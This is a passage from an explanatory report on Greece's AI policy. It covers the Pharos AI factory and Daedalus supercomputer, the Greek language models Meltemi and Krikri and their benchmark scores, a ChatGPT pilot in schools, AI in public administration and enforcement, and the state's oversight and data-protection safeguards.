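The Blueprint gives no cost or completion date for any of the six. The one furthest along supports AI ecosystems, groups of start-ups, researchers and investors who share computing power, data and advice. It centred on a Greek bid for an EU-backed AI factory. The EU chose that bid, Pharos, in December 2024, about two weeks after the committee met Mitsotakis, so Greece had already applied by then. TheTimes.gr reported that Pharos has a budget of 30 million euros over 36 months, half of it from the EU's supercomputing partnership. Pharos has since taken on its first four clients, according to its chief executive in Euro2day's *Papastergiou*.

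The Greek language and culture data space has made partial progress. The committee found that the language models of 2024 worked much worse in Greek than in English, and argued that adding a little Greek text after training gives only superficial results. It therefore wanted a large, well-organised collection of Greek texts and cultural works, with clear licences, that developers anywhere could use to train models. Pharos has an open Greek language model, and Greek research centres take part in EU projects to extend other open models to Greek. These models are useful, but models are made from such collections and can't replace them. Authors and publishers also need to know on what terms developers may use their work.

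The project to make Greece a model nation in data would catalogue the data that public bodies hold, set common standards, and open suitable data to other agencies, researchers and companies. The sandbox in Law 5321 covers one part of this. The catalogue matters more than the sandbox, because hospitals and start-ups can't ask for data they don't know exists.

The research and education institute would be a new graduate school for Greek and foreign students, with its own law, a "substantial endowment" and perhaps a partner university abroad. It would also train executives and advise the government. The OECD lists it as planned, with no starting year or funding. Proto Thema (2025) reported that in October 2025 the Athens University of Economics and Business agreed to work with two research centres, including Demokritos, through a network called SynAI. Such cooperation may reduce the fragmentation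 the committee complained about, but it doesn't create new posts for young researchers to return to in Greece.

The AI education platform would offer vetted online courses to pupils, teachers and workers, pay course creators according to use, and host competitions. The state would subsidise access for students and other groups. The OECD also gives no starting year or budget for this project. Funding probably explains much of the difference between these two projects and Pharos. The EU offered to pay half of an AI factory and set a deadline for applications, whereas an endowment or a national platform needs a Greek minister to find the funds and defend them every year.

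The last flagship is a global forum on AI ethics, with an annual meeting in Greece, public courses, and an observatory that would track how AI affects democracy around the world. It's unclear how far the government has got with either the forum or the observatory. The OECD describes a different AI observatory, which would monitor the national strategy by collecting figures on Greek companies, courses and research, rather than track AI's effects on democracy.

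## How has his government used AI, and with what safeguards?

### Daedalus and Pharos

On 19 October 2026, Mitsotakis and his digital governance minister, Dimitris Papastergiou, opened the national supercomputer, Daedalus, in the old mining town of Lavrio, as Δούνης reported. It cost 58.9 million euros, according to Enikos' *Ο «Δαίδαλος» δίνει φτερά στην οικονομία* (2026). Daedalus is the computing core of Pharos, the AI factory that won EU backing in December 2024.

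Kostis Hatzidakis, the Deputy Prime Minister, often points out that Greece planned the Daedalus supercomputer before ChatGPT became popular. The EU's supercomputing partnership picked Greece as a host in June 2022, five months before ChatGPT came out. But Daedalus took more than four years to open. It runs on Nvidia's GH200 chips (Amprazis, 2026, *«ΔΑΙΔΑΛΟΣ»*), which Nvidia launched in 2023 and has since replaced with faster ones. Pharos, which is built around Daedalus and has funding for only 36 months, has had to spend a good part of that time without it.

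Daedalus reached 85.69 petaflops in testing, or about 86 million billion calculations a second. It ranks 31st on the TOP500 list of the world's fastest supercomputers and 23rd on the companion list for energy efficiency, according to the newspaper Makedonia's *ΔΑΙΔΑΛΟΣ* (2026). Judging by other supercomputers that use the same chip, it probably has around 2,000 of them. Meta used up to 16,000 chips of that generation to train the largest of its Llama 3.1 models in 2024. Greece can therefore adapt existing models and train small ones from scratch, but it can't build a rival to the leading ones. When the EU chose Pharos, Mitsotakis said Greece was "now playing in the European Champions League" of AI infrastructure, as AMNA's *PM Mitsotakis* reports. Greece does now have a place in that group, but several other members have much bigger systems.

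The Daedalus supercomputer is intended for universities, research centres, start-ups and larger companies. Newpost's *Υπερυπολογιστής «ΔΑΙΔΑΛΟΣ»* (2026) lists health, wildfires, industry and research among its uses. GRNET, the state body that runs computing networks for Greek universities, planned to give researchers access gradually from December 2026, according to Enikos' *Τι προσδοκούν από τον υπερυπολογιστή ΔΑΙΔΑΛΟ πανεπιστήμια, ερευνητικά κέντρα και startups* (2026), so the benefits are still only expected. Much will depend on whose jobs run first, since a wildfire forecast is useless if it has to wait behind a week-long chemistry simulation.

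### Teaching a language model Greek

Greece's two best-known language models, Meltemi and Krikri, are older than Daedalus. Both come from the Institute for Language and Speech Processing, part of the publicly funded Athena Research Center. The institute's researchers took models that foreign companies had trained mostly on English and trained them further on Greek.

A language model processes text as tokens, which are whole words or fragments from a fixed vocabulary. Voukoutis, Roussis and colleagues (2024), in *Meltemi*, found that Mistral 7B, the model they started from, broke an average Greek word into 6.8 tokens and an English one into 1.5. Since each token requires computation, the same text took more than four times as much computation to process in Greek. Greek is also a tiny part of what the large companies train on, so their models learn less of its grammar and less about Greek law,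 history and customs.

The researchers began by nearly doubling the model's vocabulary, to 61,362 tokens, which cut the average Greek word to about 1.5 tokens. New tokens have no learned meaning, so the researchers gave each one a starting value by averaging the values of the old fragments it replaced. They trained only these additions first, then the whole model. The training text came to 54.5 billion tokens, 43.4 billion of them Greek. Most of the rest was English, because a model trained only on Greek for weeks can lose what it learned before. Finally, they trained a chat version on examples of better and worse answers, most of them translated.

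Meltemi's average score on Greek tests was 20.2 percentage points above Mistral's, but its English score was about 6 points lower. In *Krikri*, Roussis, Voukoutis and colleagues (2025) adapted Meta's Llama 3.1 8B in the same way, using a larger collection of 91 billion tokens, 56.7 billion of them Greek. They also added mathematics, computer code, and questions and answers that stronger models had written. English scores did not fall, and the Greek average rose from 48.7% to 59.5%. The score on Greek medical exam questions rose from 33.4% to 53.8%.

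In the same paper, Llama 3.1 scored slightly higher than Meltemi on the Greek tests, even before it was given extra training on Greek. Meta had overtaken Meltemi within months, as a side effect of building a better general model.

For a broader comparison, Zhang, Konomi and colleagues (2026) tested more than 80 models in *GreekMMLU*. They collected 21,805 multiple-choice questions from Greek exams, from primary school to professional licences, and used the public part for these tests. The table shows some of their results beside those from the Krikri paper, which tested the versions without chat training.

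| Model | Average on six Greek tests (Roussis and colleagues) | Greek exam questions (Zhang and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Meltemi 7B | 47.9% | 60.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48.7% | 59.6% |
| Krikri 8B | 59.5% | 66.5% |
| Gemma 3 12B (Google) | – | 75.3% |
| GPT-5.2 (OpenAI) | – | 87.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash (Google) | – | 93.2% |

Extra training in Greek clearly helps a model of a given size, but size and general quality help more. Even on specifically Greek subjects, such as mythology and traditions, Gemini scored 95.4% and Krikri 74.7%.

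The Greek language itself may be an exception. Kyriazi, Kasoura and Prokopidis (2026), in *Pass or Fail?*, tested Krikri on university entrance exams against two open models three to four times its size. Krikri lost badly in mathematics but came first on the multiple-choice and true-or-false questions in Greek language, with 96.7% against 86.7% for both other models. I'm inclined to make less of this than they do, because the percentages fit a set of only 30 questions, which would make the lead three answers, and one of the paper's authors also helped build Krikri.

 

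The main argument for a Greek model is therefore control. A hospital can run Krikri on its own computers without sending patients' records abroad, and researchers can examine and change it. But its independence is limited, since it is subject to Meta's licence and its makers thank Amazon's cloud division and GRNET for helping them get computing power. *Maistros* (Giarelis, Mastrokostas and Karacapilidis, 2026) describes a newer Greek model, built at the University of Patras by training a French one on 2,000 questions and answers that GPT-5 wrote and people corrected.

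Daedalus can loosen one of these ties. Krikri's main training took 16 chips about 50 days, or 800 chip-days. If Daedalus has 2,000 similar chips, it could in principle do that work in half a day. Roussis and colleagues acknowledge that they did not systematically test Krikri for risks such as discrimination and misinformation, so a ministry would have to do that before using the model with the public.

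### ChatGPT in secondary schools

The government moved to bring AI into schools without waiting for a Greek model. In September 2025 it signed a memorandum with OpenAI, Endeavor Greece and the Onassis Foundation, a Greek charitable foundation. OpenAI agreed to provide ChatGPT Edu, a version of its chatbot for educational institutions, and the government agreed to try it in secondary schools. The partners also planned an accelerator programme to give start-ups access to OpenAI's technology, advice from its engineers and contacts abroad. A memorandum of this kind states intentions and usually can't be enforced in court.

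Training began in November 2025 with teachers at 20 schools, who practised using the chatbot for lesson plans and research. The government planned to extend the training nationwide from January 2026 and to give older pupils supervised access in the spring. Twenty schools is a sensible size for the kind of test the advisory committee had wanted, but two months is too short to show whether the chatbot improves learning.

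Officials of OLME, the secondary teachers' union, warned that heavy use of the chatbot would weaken pupils' critical thinking, and argued that repairing run-down buildings and raising staff pay should come first. *Ο Χατζηδάκης παρουσίασε τους 4 άξονες για την τεχνητή νοημοσύνη* (Δελημήτρου, 2026) reports that Hatzidakis has since said children should learn to use these tools without handing over their judgement to them. Both sides want pupils to keep thinking for themselves, which depends on how they use the chatbot.

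There is good evidence on this from an experiment that Hamsa Bastani and colleagues ran with nearly a thousand pupils at a Turkish high school. Pupils who practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot solved 48% more problems than pupils without it, but did 17% worse in an exam where no one had it. A second version, which gave hints and held back the answers, largely removed the harm. Greek schools could run a similar comparison, including an exam without the chatbot, because counting the teachers who have attended a course would not answer OLME's objection.

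OpenAI says it does not train its models on ChatGPT Edu conversations by default, but it still processes what teenagers type, which may include things they would not tell a teacher. Dependence on one supplier is harder to avoid. Once teachers have built their lessons around one product, switching will be expensive for a school, whatever the supplier later charges. The government has also signed memoranda with other AI companies, which give it some bargaining power only if lesson materials work with more than one chatbot.

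### Civil servants, cameras and tenders

In December 2023 the Ministry of Digital Governance put a trial version of an assistant called mAigov on the state's online portal. People describe what they need in ordinary language, and it directs them to the right service or explains which papers to bring. This is a good use of a language model, since Greek procedures are hard to find and most mistakes are easy to correct, though not, for example, a wrong answer that makes somebody miss a deadline. A Canadian tribunal ruled in 2024 that an airline had to honour what its chatbot told a passenger, and Greeks could reasonably expect the same from their state.

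The land registry has also used AI to read property contracts and pick out what its lawyers need to verify. The US International Trade Administration's *Greece Information Technology National AI Strategy* reports significant efficiency gains from pilot projects in contract review, but gives no figures for time saved or errors made. Errors matter because a mistake in a land register can go unnoticed until the owner tries to sell.

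Using AI for enforcement is more sensitive. The tax authority uses software to choose which taxpayers to audit. In late 2025, the government began a trial of eight AI cameras in the Athens region that detect drivers holding a phone or not wearing a seat belt, and it plans a national network of about 2,000. Drivers can dispute a camera's photograph, but taxpayers selected by the software may never learn why they were chosen. If past auditors concentrated on certain trades, software trained on their files will tend to select people in those trades again.

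Mitsotakis wants to use AI in public procurement next. In Dublin on 13 November 2026, he said it would make tenders faster and simpler and add transparency indicators, according to Cretalive. Software could, for instance, flag contracts that attract only one bidder. He also set a goal of making every civil servant familiar with AI within three to four years.

The Interior Ministry is now planning AI courses for all public employees, with a basic level for everyone and further training for those whose jobs require it. Newpost's *Σχέδιο για εκπαίδευση όλων των δημοσίων υπαλλήλων* (2026) counts more than 59,000 attendances at AI courses since 2023, including repeat attendances by the same person. Greece has over half a million public employees, so at most about one in ten has had any training. The ministry is also developing an "AI Living Lab" to test applications in real administrative procedures.

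Google and Microsoft are partners in the training, and civil servants practise on their products, Gemini, NotebookLM and Copilot. It makes sense to learn on tools that people will use, but some of these employees will later help decide which software the state buys, and they will know two suppliers' products much better than anyone else's. The planned lessons on judging whether an AI answer is reliable would be more convincing if someone other than the suppliers taught them.

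Hatzidakis set out four priorities on 24 November 2026, at a technology forum run by the accounting firm Grant Thornton:

- Small and medium-sized businesses should get financial help with computing power and specialised software, as well as advice. He said that more firms now use AI, but few use advanced tools or have made them part of their daily work.
- The state should use AI where people will notice it soonest. Besides procurement, he named hospital resources, early diagnosis, searches of case law and the organisation of court files.
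- Schools and employers should teach the necessary skills, and all civil servants should learn the basic tools within four years.
- Greece should produce AI applications of its own, which it might also export.

Most of this is familiar from the Blueprint, two years earlier. Mitsotakis explained part of the delay in July 2026, when he admitted that AI offers more than the state can apply (Αποστόλου, 2026, *Μητσοτάκης για AI*). His answer was to choose particular fields in which Greece can lead and to work with companies that want to try out new technology there. Choosing is wise, but the four priorities cover most of the economy and the whole civil service, so they exclude little. Working with companies needs more care, since a company that wants to experiment may not be interested in the problem that a Greek hospital most needs to solve.

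### Who checks the state?

Ministers give much the same assurance about all these uses. Hatzidakis said that people must remain responsible for critical decisions, and Vivi Charalampogianni, the deputy interior minister, said that the civil servant keeps control, evaluates the results and answers for the final decision. This is the right principle, but an official with 200 files to clear by Friday will approve most of what the software suggests. For oversight to be real, officials need time to disagree with the software, and it helps if someone counts how often they do.

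The clearest test of these safeguards so far has been in the migrant camps. In April 2024 the Hellenic Data Protection Authority fined the Ministry of Migration and Asylum 175,000 euros over two systems in its reception centres. Centaur combines cameras and drones with software that analyses movement and alerts guards. Hyperion controls who enters and leaves, using cards and fingerprints. Civil-society groups, including Homo Digitalis and the Hellenic League for Human Rights, had asked the authority to investigate the systems.

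The authority found that the ministry's assessments of the risks to people's data were incomplete, and that it had not cooperated properly with the investigation. It gave the ministry three months to comply but did not order it to switch the systems off. Fines on a ministry are paid with taxpayers' money. The case shows that an independent Greek authority will act against a ministry, but also that its action can come late, since the assessments are meant to find problems before anyone installs the cameras.

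Law 4961 of 2022 required public bodies to assess the effects of certain AI systems before using them and to publish information about those systems. Law 5321 of 2026, which applies the EU AI Act, replaces the 2022 law's provisions on AI governance, according to the OECD's *AI initiatives from Greece*. The EU had set August 2025 as the deadline for naming the authorities that enforce the Act.

The new law's register of AI systems used by public bodies could be its most useful part, because people can't challenge a system they don't know about, but its value depends on which systems it leaves out. The EU's own database puts entries for police, migration and border systems in a section the public cannot see. If Greece does the same, systems like Centaur will be missing from the public list.

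The EU AI Act also covers less of the Greek state than its reputation suggests. Software that helps doctors diagnose disease or judges interpret the law will often count as high-risk, which brings strict duties. But the Act does not list procurement among its high-risk uses, and its preamble says that software for the administrative work of tax authorities should not count as high-risk law enforcement. In those two areas, Greeks have to rely on data protection law, ordinary administrative law and whatever Parliament adds. A duty to assess every system that affects people's rights, whatever its category under the Act, would close much of the gap.

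Greece has also named four bodies that can demand documentation on high-risk systems when fundamental rights are at stake: the data protection authority, the Ombudsman, the National Commission for Human Rights and ADAE, which protects the privacy of communications. The Act requires a data protection authority or an equally independent body to supervise systems used by the police, border guards and courts.

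In September 2023, while ADAE was examining the intelligence service's role in the wiretapping affair, a parliamentary committee replaced several of ADAE's members. Opposition parties said the vote fell short of the majority the constitution requires. To be independent, an authority that inspects the government's AI will need members the government cannot replace during an investigation.
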